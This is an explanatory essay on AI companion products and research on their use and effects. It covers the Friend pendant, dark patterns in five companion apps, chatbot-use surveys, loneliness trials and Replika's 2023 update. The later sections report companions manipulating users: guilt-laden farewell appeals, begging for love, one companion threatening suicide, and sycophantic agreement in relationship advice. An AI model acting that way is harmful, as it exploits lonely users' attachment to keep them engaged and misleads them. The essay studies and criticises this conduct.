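Friend is a white plastic disc with an always-on microphone, worn on a cord around the neck. It sends what it hears to a language model, and the replies arrive as messages on the wearer's phone. MacRumors' *New 'Friend' Necklace Offers AI Companionship* (2024) reported its announcement in July 2024, when the price was $99. The device would also send messages unprompted. Its creator, Avi Schiffmann, called it an "expression of how lonely" he had felt. It began shipping a year later at $129.

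On 25 August 2025, Schiffmann's company began putting up posters in the New York subway. Roytburg (2025), in *People destroyed the 'friend.com' AI necklace ads with graffiti*, counts 11,000 advertisements. The slogans included "I'll never bail on dinner plans," along with promises never to leave dirty dishes in the sink and to watch a whole series with the owner.

The promises about dishes and dinner are true, but they would be true of any inanimate object, because they offer only the absence of human faults. Only the promise about the series depends on the pendant's technology. *A debate about AI plays out on New York City's subway walls* (The Star, 2025, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that Schiffmann wrote the posters himself after seeing advertisements for pet adoption on buses, which he thought were "kind of selling you a companion". The transit authority rejected another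 of his lines, "Your friend group isn't diverse enough".

People wrote on the posters or tore them down. Some wrote about surveillance, and others told readers to make a real friend. afaqs' *AI startup Friend's New York subway ad blitz met with vandalism, backlash* also records the message "stop profiting off of loneliness". (It dates the campaign to 25 September, but that is when Schiffmann first responded to the criticism online.) A website where visitors could deface a virtual poster received nearly 6,000 entries in under a week. Adam Alter, a marketing professor at New York University, thought much of the trouble came from the product's name, because people feel that software can't simulate genuine friendship.

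Schiffmann said he had left white space on the posters for people to write on. He also denied that the pendant was meant to replace anyone. He told the Times that people already share a room with pets and children, so "Why not an AI?"

Sales are a better measure of public interest than graffiti on the posters, because people who are only mildly interested don't write on posters. By early October 2025 the company had sold about 3,100 pendants at $129 each and shipped only around 1,000 of them. The campaign cost about $1 million, so even if the posters had produced every sale, the advertising would have cost more than $300 per pendant. Schiffmann claimed that the median user sent 238 messages a day, or about one every four minutes for sixteen hours. If so, the few people who had a pendant used it a great deal, unless the count includes speech that the microphone overheard.

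In 2024 Schiffmann described the pendant's value to a reporter, Eva Roytburg. He said that someone whose girlfriend had just broken up with them would pay any amount to talk to a friend that had been there and could tell them what they did wrong. Roytburg was in nearly the same situation a year later, when someone broke up with her while she was wearing the pendant. *I tried the viral AI 'Friend' necklace everyone's talking about* (Roytburg, 2025) describes how she checked her phone for advice and found a message about "wild fragments" and a question about whether everything was all good. When she asked the pendant for help, she got a request to explain what had happened.

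During Roytburg's two-week test, the pendant usually took seven to ten seconds to reply and sometimes never did. The software did not retain her name, and it called her a "bright, happy yellow" person after she had said her favourite colour was green. It occasionally worked. When she mentioned "that Irish guy" who had bothered her in a bar, it linked the phrase to the right man. She tested only one pendant and admits that she mumbles, but Schiffmann did not dispute her account and said they were working on it.

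A new version of the Friend pendant went on sale in July 2026 for $249, with a speaker to answer aloud. *Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price* (Popa, 2026) reports that the pendant's memories of its owner last only 30 days unless the owner pays $9.99 a month. Engadget's *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse* suggests that a friend that forgets you every 30 days might be worse than the fee. The company also pledged never to issue an update that erases what a companion has become. That promise is sensible for people who might grow attached to the pendant, but the pricing partly undermines it, because an owner who stops paying will have a companion with the same voice but no memory of last month.

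### Five apps, screen by screen

Apps sold as companions have many more users than the pendant. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines five of them in detail: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. The researchers listed over 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise a character.

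In app-store descriptions, AI companion companies make the claims about relationships that advertisers of voice assistants mostly avoided or joked about. HiWaifu offers a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". Paradot promises "support, companionship, solace", and Replika claims it can improve mental well-being.

One researcher used each app on a freshly reset Android phone, following a script and recording the screen. They created an account and a character, explored the free features, then bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried what these unlocked, and cancelled. They also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it would send. Two researchers then separately reviewed each app's recordings, marking anything relevant to a list of questions, and compared notes.

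Nearly half of the 575 annotations Rauh and colleagues made (276) marked dark patterns, which are designs that steer users in the company's favour at the users' expense, whether or not anyone intended it. Many were familiar from other apps, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. Others used the companion itself. Paradot announced that a character was forming memories, but when the user tapped to see them, it showed an offer to upgrade. Replika, Linky and Paradot assigned levels to the relationship, and reaching a higher one could unlock more "intimacy". Rauh and colleagues also classed claims of "infinite" memory as misleading.

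Another 171 annotations recorded anthropomorphism. The most common kind attributed emotions, desires or other inner states to the character. Characters also proposed going for coffee or taking a walk together. Replika keeps a "diary" of what a character supposedly did and thought while the user was away.

The researchers also told each character that they were going to cancel and delete the app. Nomi's character wrote "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Replika's character asked for a reason. HiWaifu's reply described the character walking away, and Paradot sent a picture of the character's blank face. These were single messages, so they show that such replies occur in ordinary use, but not how often.

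Rauh and colleagues describe a large gap between how the apps are marketed and how they perform. HiWaifu advertises "exceptionally smart, rich and complex conversations", but they recorded 65 faults across the five apps, including crashes, malformed hands in pictures and a model that wrote the user's lines as well as its own. The assessment is preliminary, as they say, because they sent only a few messages to each character. They could not test the most important promise, that a companion will know somebody better after months than on the first day.

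The study also had no comparison group. Language-learning apps and mobile games use daily rewards and reminders too, so the counts don't show that companion apps are more manipulative than other apps. The test user was always a man looking for female characters, which may have affected how much sexual content appeared, most of it in Linky. The findings about the relationship itself are stronger, because games can make players feel bad about missing a day but rarely present themselves as hurt.

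### Companies that set limits

In August 2025, ten months after promising a companion for everyone, Suleyman published an essay arguing that companies should build AI for people and not "to be a digital person". In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wanted systems to present themselves only as AI and not claim to feel shame or jealousy. Nomi's plea would break that rule. The promise and the essay are compatible in principle, since a product could remember a user's hard week and be kind about it without claiming to suffer when the user leaves. But two months after the essay, Microsoft gave Copilot an optional animated face called Mico.

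In an IBM article, Francesca Rossi, who leads the company's work on AI ethics, suggested that designers make such systems look like assistants and not companions. She explained that this is difficult because natural language, memory and empathy are each useful separately, but people tend to see a person in a product that has all three. Copilot and Alexa+ already combine them for practical reasons, so a company may need to make a deliberate effort to avoid selling something that feels like a companion.

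Companies also limit who may use these products. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for people under 18 in November 2025. Apple says that Siri won't act as a romantic partner, but it sells other companies' companions in its App Store. In November 2026 it announced that companions offering romantic or sexual interactions must carry an 18+ rating. Developers have to comply by 12 January 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). The rule doesn't restrict what the apps promise, so developers may still market an app to adults as a loving boyfriend.

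Companies that rarely advertise friendship are also paying attention to AI companions. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) reports on a Stanford workshop that Anthropic helped to organise, with participants from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI.

Companies keep announcing new companions. *Mori might be the cutest AI companion robot yet* (Mangalam, 2026) describes a small robot, announced in October by OKA Technology of Singapore, that reacts to its owner like a pet. Promising a pet may be shrewder than promising a friend, because people don't expect a pet to remember their manager's name. Similarly, people in the travel-bot experiment were most pleased with the service when they had expected the bot to be like a toddler.

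### Old claims and new ones

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) separates companions from assistants much as Wilks did, by whether the product is built around a continuing relationship or a task. The table applies the four tests derived from Wilks and Natale to companies' claims, but doesn't record whether those claims were true.

| Product | Memory of the person | Open-ended conversation | Starts a conversation unasked | The relationship is the point |
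|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, 2011–12 | Contacts and calendar | "A conversation with your iPhone", illustrated mostly with errands | No | No, except as a joke |
| Cortana, 2014–15 | Learns about the user, for recommendations | Chitchat on the side | Reminders only | No |
| Alexa, 2014 | Lists | Questions and jokes | No | No |
| Gates's agent, 2023 | A deep understanding of the user's life | "Nuanced conversations" | Suggestions about tasks | No |
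| Alexa+, 2025 | Preferences, purchases, family details | "Virtually anything" | Alerts about traffic and sales | No, but it feels like a friend |
| Copilot, 2024–25 | "Who you are" | Long debates, or a hard day | Suggestions and reminders | Partly |
| Friend, 2024–26 | Whatever it overhears, for 30 days or a fee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The five apps, 2025 | Up to "infinite" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The oldest claim is that people can hold a conversation with the product. Apple made it in 2011, and language models have now made it largely true. Companies also used to say that their assistants would remember a person's shopping and commute, and they now say that AI companions will remember the person's whole life.

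Starting a conversation just to talk is a newer feature, so far found mostly in products sold as friends. Friend, for example, messaged Roytburg, "Still silent over there, Eva?", whereas a traffic alert from Alexa+ serves a task. Companies were selling the relationship itself before the current products appeared. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, a chatbot presented as a sympathetic listener, in China in 2014, and Replika followed in 2017. Amazon and Microsoft now use some of the same vocabulary for Alexa+ and Copilot, but still justify them mainly by the tasks they perform.

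### The same promise, or the missing piece

Gates's past predictions alone give sceptics a good case for doubting these promises. In a 1995 book, he described an agent as "a filter that has taken on a personality and seems to show initiative", which would help people by remembering what they had done before, according to a collection of predictions at Elon University. In 2015 he was working on a "Personal Agent" at Microsoft that would work across all of a person's devices, GeekWire reported. In 2023 he again promised agents, this time within five years, and told a conference that once someone built the winning one, "you'll never go to Amazon again", according to Goldman Sachs. Between the 1995 and 2023 predictions, Microsoft released Clippy, the much-mocked paper clip in Office, and then Cortana.

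Gates answered the Clippy objection by saying that agents would be "dramatically better". Clippy was limited to one program and remembered nothing between uses. In 2025 Panay said something similar about Alexa, that Amazon's vision had always been ambitious but until then "we have been limited by the technology" (Fortune, 2025). This explanation is largely correct, though it is also convenient for a company with a new product to sell. A language model can respond usefully to "I had a bad day", which the old Alexa couldn't do.

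The defenders are right about conversation, but the sceptics have a stronger case on memory. Several apps advertised infinite memory, yet Friend failed to retain its owner's name. Gates himself wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet worked out how an agent should store information about a person.

Better conversation may matter less to whether somebody wants a companion than either side supposes. Both tend to assume that people would have wanted companions all along if the software had been good enough. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (Vidler and Middleweek, 2026) collected posts about faults in Replika from 2017 to the end of 2020, when it was far less capable, on the theory that users' complaints about bugs show what they had expected. About half of the 14,081 posts contained words of intimacy, such as "I love" or "relationship". That share is probably inflated, because intimate language appears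 to have been one of the criteria for including a post, and some users may have written "I love" about the app itself. The posts still suggest that some people became attached to a companion that talked badly, while most Alexa owners were content with a timer.

Gates no longer doubts the technology. In August 2026 he said that recent progress had far surpassed his expectations, and called for a ban on replacing people with AI in certain jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He was concerned that some workers would struggle to find other employment, but he also wanted to protect deeply personal roles, such as caregiving.

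## How people use AI companions and with what effects

Few American adults say they use a chatbot for company. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% used chatbots, with about a quarter of all adults using them every day. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of all adults used them to search for information, the most common use, while 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

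These percentages include the half of the public who never use a chatbot. Among people who do, about one in five have used one for emotional support and one in twelve for companionship. Four percent of American adults is more than ten million people.

Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* shows that younger adults were more likely to use chatbots in both of these ways.

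| Ever use a chatbot | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To search for information | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| For fun or entertainment | 33% | 36% | 20% | 7% |
| For emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| For companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Researchers have mostly tested the Echo as company on people in their seventies, the age group least likely to use a chatbot that way.

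Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions range from 12% to about 75%, depending on the survey question. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 12% of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Gizmodo reports that Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of technology, found that about one in three used them for social interaction and relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which roughly three-quarters had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The three-quarters figure could include teenagers who talk to a cartoon character on Character.AI for fun. The lower figures come from questions about what teenagers used chatbots for, so they are a better guide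 to how many use one as they would a friend.

### Counting messages and counting people

Companionship looks even rarer in the logs of general assistants. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% involved games and role-play, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. (Gizmodo's article mistakenly gives 0.4% as the figure for relationships and personal reflection.) The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* explains that the 1.9% includes requests for advice about relationships and feelings, so it doesn't measure how many people treat ChatGPT as a friend.

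In the same year, Anthropic studied about 4.46 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. People sought emotional support or personal advice in 2.9% of them, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% (Iyer, 2025, *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think*).

Newer studies by both companies measured somewhat different things. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026. Relationships were the subject of 12% of these, or about 0.7% of all conversations. The rise from 2.9% to 6% doesn't show that people have become more attached to Claude, because the newer category includes questions about careers and money. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking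 were still the leading uses of ChatGPT.

Messages seeking company or emotional support can be a small share of all chatbot messages but come from a much larger share of users. Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 200 messages a month. Ninety of them ask only about recipes, homework and spreadsheets. The other ten each have one bad evening and send 30 messages about it. Those 300 messages are only 1.5% of the 20,000 sent, but they come from 10% of the people. If one of those ten had hardly anyone else to talk to and used all 200 messages for company, the share would rise to only about 2.4%.

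Small percentages of a very large number also add up. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 48 million.

Sorting messages by subject may also miss some use of ChatGPT for company. OpenAI sorts messages by purpose too, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without wanting information or action. In the 2025 study, nearly half of users were asking for information, 40% wanted something done and the rest were expressing themselves, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. So more than a tenth of use had no task to finish, which was one of the tests of a companion in the first section. Some of those users may have been sharing opinions, about football for example, without seeking company. On the other hand, a lonely person who asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe because they want to talk to somebody would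 count as asking for information.

Personal conversations with Claude rose from around 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), and emotional support was among the subjects that grew. Loneliness may contribute, since people who live alone are likely to miss their colleagues at weekends, but the share could also rise because people aren't at work.

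### Tools that people befriend, and friends that people use as tools

None of these logs includes apps sold as companions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Character.AI had about 28 million active users in 2024, Chai 4 million and Replika 2.5 million. OpenAI says that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT. If 4% of them used it for company, that group would outnumber the three apps' combined 2024 users.

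People use the same companion app for different purposes. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with its chatbots in their own words, then asked again about a year later. Among the 331 people who answered both times and still used chatbots, 40% at first described a supportive companion and 44% described a tool, assistant or system, with some describing both. A year later, the figures were 42% and 41%. Only 3% to 4% described a romantic or intimate partner. The number who mentioned any kind of companionship grew from 173 to 217, so some people who had not started out wanting company seem to have found it.

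About a third of American adults own a smart speaker, and companies have rebuilt the assistants in many of them. Satisfaction scores are weak evidence of whether people now talk to these assistants for longer. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports scores that YouGov collected in Britain between March and July 2026. Claude came first with 56.2, ChatGPT scored 46.0, Alexa scored 42.6, and Siri was near the bottom. The ranking doesn't separate Alexa+ from the older version, and YouGov finished before Apple released Siri AI. People might also be equally satisfied with Alexa+ whether they talk to it about their day or use it to time pasta.

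In YouGov's data, ChatGPT scored 63.7 points higher among current users than among former users. Studies of an app's current users will therefore miss most of the disappointment with it.

### From one conversation to three weeks

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested a claim they had heard from Replika's chief executive and investors, that lonely people use the app and feel less lonely as a result. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness before and after a single session of talking to an AI companion, talking to a person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos.

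In another experiment, people talked to a companion built on the language model GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. The companion reduced loneliness over the week. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which later reused the conversations, reports 314 participants.

To find out why loneliness fell, the researchers compared a sympathetic companion with an AI assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot that could do only basic tasks. The companion reduced loneliness partly because it was better at conversation, but mainly because people felt heard, meaning they felt it received what they said with attention, empathy and respect. The older voice assistants, which gave prepared replies, were bad at making people feel heard.

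Longer trials have been less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment at the university with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted another first-year student picked at random, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence in a journal. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

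For the three-week trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion every day or to play word games. They found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, according to a summary of the trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). People who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had more influence on how they dealt with other people. The researchers predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the word games, and four weeks after the trial the games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

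| Length | People | What the companion was compared with | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | Not comparable with the rest | A person, YouTube, doing nothing | As good as a person, better than YouTube |
| One week, 15 minutes a day | 314 | A control group | Reduced it |
| Two weeks, daily | 296 | Texting another student, writing a sentence | No better than writing a sentence |
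| Three weeks, daily | 183 | Word games | No overall effect |

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that relief fades. A person can feel less lonely after a good conversation and be as lonely as ever the next morning. This would explain why a single session looks so good, but it would explain the week-long result only if the benefit runs out between the first week and the second.

The comparison groups may matter more. Doing nothing for 15 minutes is dull, so almost anything pleasant should beat it. Writing about your day, playing a word game or just taking part in a study gives you something to do and perhaps to look forward to. If the companion's benefit came mostly from this, it would disappear once the other group had a daily activity too. Watching YouTube is a fairer comparison than doing nothing, but unlike writing a journal, it doesn't involve putting your own feelings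 into words.

First-semester students live among hundreds of others who are also looking for friends, so a stranger's text message could lead to coffee the next week. Texting strangers is less useful to an 80-year-old who rarely leaves home. But the evidence for older people is thin. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 95 people in the AI groups and 95 in the control groups. The average reduction in loneliness was 0.67 standard deviations, which would be substantial. However, the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the trials can't show whether these systems help.

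### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. They measured how much people had made chatbots part of their daily lives, used them for companionship and confided in them. At the second survey, people who scored higher on any of these measures also tended to report spending less time with others in person and having lower well-being.

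Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. A person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. A person who spent one standard deviation more time with people had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying these figures gives an estimated drop in well-being from displacement of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

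The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it is also hard to tell which changed first. Someone who loses touch with friends may turn to Character.AI because of it, and the results would look the same as if using Character.AI had caused the loss of contact. Heavy use at the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers allowed for earlier well-being and later use. Nearly two-thirds of the original group never answered the second survey, and 108 of those who did had stopped using Character.AI.

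The study also found that people who used chatbots intensively at the start were later more likely to still be using them, to use them for company and to confide in them. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier research, including a 2025 randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, had mostly overlooked how use changes over time. A trial of a few weeks can't easily detect such changes, because the researchers decide how often people talk to the chatbot.

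Most chatbot users don't notice much effect on their loneliness. *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (Verasight, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 496 Americans, 40% of whom had never used a chatbot. Among those who had, three-quarters said it had made no difference to how lonely they felt, about 17% said it had helped, and 8% said it had made things worse. Only about 25 people said it had made things worse, so the exact ratio of people helped to people harmed isn't reliable. People are also poor judges of how lonely they would have been without a chatbot.

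*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, rates findings from experiments and studies over time that chatbots help with loneliness as "emerging evidence". The review accepts that some groups of users have come to depend on chatbots or see less of other people, but concludes that nobody has yet measured how often chatbots cause this across the population. This seems right, because trials have mostly recruited people who weren't already attached to a companion, while the most worrying accounts come from people who were.

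### When Replika changed the subject

In early 2023, many Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Paying subscribers could flirt and engage in sexual role-play with it. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that children could reach sexual content. It threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide revenue. The company tightened its age checks and removed sexual role-play for users in all countries. Companions that had returned users' advances the day before now replied, "let's change the subject".

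The company didn't explain the change clearly or say how long it would last. Users wrote on Reddit about rejection and heartbreak, and the moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compared posts from before and after the update and found that it led to mourning and worse mental health among users. They argue that users felt they had lost a particular companion, even though the app, name and picture were unchanged, because people identify someone by character and manner more than by name or face.

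As part of the same research, the team surveyed 101 Replika users. On average, they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. But they volunteered through Reddit forums about Replika, including one called "replikarefuge", so they were probably among the most devoted users. The posts have a similar weakness, since users who didn't mind the update had little reason to write about it. Still, the posts do show that some users were truly distressed, and the timing makes it hard to argue that those users were simply unhappy already.

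This kind of expectation gap barely existed with Siri or Alexa. If an assistant couldn't follow a question about tomorrow's weather, the user had expected an ability it never had. Replika's users had been getting what they expected, in some cases for years, before the company took it away. The company had a good reason to act, because keeping children away from sexual content is more important than keeping a product unchanged. However, better age checks alone might have achieved that without altering every adult's companion.

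General assistants have had a milder version of this problem. ITPro mentions that ChatGPT users complained when the chatbot's "voice" changed after OpenAI updated the model. OpenAI judges a model mostly by what it can do, so it could fairly regard a new one as an improvement. Users accustomed to one manner of speaking may disagree, just as few people would welcome a cleverer replacement for a friend. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues expected added features to cause distress too, if those features made the companion seem like someone else.

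### Saying goodbye

Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp searched conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general-purpose chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a newer well-being app. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye, and in very long conversations more than half did.

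The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai, respond when users say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the reply used one of six kinds of emotional appeal to keep the user talking. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the character had just taken, or described the character physically stopping the user from leaving.

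A language model wrote the users' side of these conversations, including the goodbyes that the paper's summary calls "real farewells". It exchanged four pairs of messages with each character and then said goodbye. The apps produced the replies, so the finding holds as a test of the apps, but it doesn't measure how often people receive such appeals. If 12% to 23% of conversations include a goodbye and 37% of goodbyes get an appeal, people would receive one in 4% to 9% of conversations. That is a rough guess, because the two sets of figures come from mostly different apps.

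Appeals such as "You're leaving already?" keep people talking after they say goodbye. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the appeals increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, since people who have said goodbye normally do very little more. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include the angry replies.

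The same appeals made people more likely to say that they would leave the app, criticise it to others and consider the company legally liable. Needy and coercive replies had the worst effects. A company that allows such replies prolongs conversations but risks losing customers. That trade-off is bad for a business that sells subscriptions, though it may be better for one that sells advertising.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) examines what happens over a longer relationship. The researchers held interviews of about an hour with each of 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, so the researchers could read what the companions had written instead of relying on participants' memories.

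The companions coaxed people to keep talking, claimed to need care and pushed for a more serious relationship. Some started unwanted sexual exchanges or begged for love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship.

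The sample can't show how common this is, because it consisted of sixteen people who answered notices on Reddit, RedNote and Discord or had written publicly about their experiences. The transcripts also can't show that anybody designed it. Language models learn from many stories in which lovers plead and threaten, and may produce such a scene without being told to. Rauh and colleagues, who recorded similar pleas, avoided this problem by counting dark patterns regardless of intention. Intention matters less once a company knows about the behavior. The company can read its own logs and train its model not to do this, and if it doesn't, it is at least tolerating the behavior.

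Companies sometimes make this kind of correction. Anthropic, which writes that talking to Claude should be like talking to "a brilliant friend", measured how often Claude agreed with people too readily. Using an automated check, it found this in 9% of conversations about personal guidance but in 25% of those about relationships. In these, Claude might accept one person's account of a quarrel and say their partner was in the wrong. Anthropic used this finding to train its next models, and reports that the rate for relationship advice then halved. Excessive agreement is harder to notice than a plea not to leave, because most people like to hear that they are right.

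### A different gap

The best chatbots can now hold a conversation, which people originally complained that voice assistants couldn't do. For some people, a short talk with one of these chatbots is about as comforting as a talk with a stranger. This is a large change from 2018, when nobody had won Amazon's prize for a program that could chat sensibly for twenty minutes.

New users may even expect too little. People in De Freitas and colleagues' loneliness experiments underestimated how much a companion would help them. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress. For loneliness, the figures were 39% and 19%, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*.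 Many of those people have never used a chatbot for that purpose, so the figures measure chatbots' reputation rather than their effects. But a product with a poor reputation can easily exceed expectations in a first conversation, as the travel bot did when people thought it was modelled on a toddler.

Promises that go beyond conversation are harder to keep. Replika's description in Apple's app store has told customers that it makes them feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you". There is some experimental evidence that users feel heard, but De Freitas and colleagues write that such systems can't feel concern, which would make the claim about caring false. It isn't clear how many buyers believe that claim. People in Chen and colleagues' experiment rated a language model's emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale, even after watching a video that compared it to a caring friend.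 Users can feel better for having been heard even if they know the app doesn't care about them, so fewer may be disappointed than one would expect from a false promise.

A confidant keeps secrets, but according to ITPro, Sam Altman has warned people not to use ChatGPT as a therapist because the law doesn't protect what they tell it. Someone could get excellent advice about a divorce from ChatGPT for months before discovering that the lack of legal protection mattered.

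Constancy may be the hardest promise to keep, because software companies update their products, respond to regulators, change their prices and sometimes close. Echo buyers found out within days what the device couldn't do, and could settle for using it to set timers without losing much. A companion's user may have a year of good conversations, and come to rely on them, before being disappointed. Asking about that person's expectations before they download the app and again a week later would miss the disappointment, because they only came to expect a lasting relationship after they had started one.
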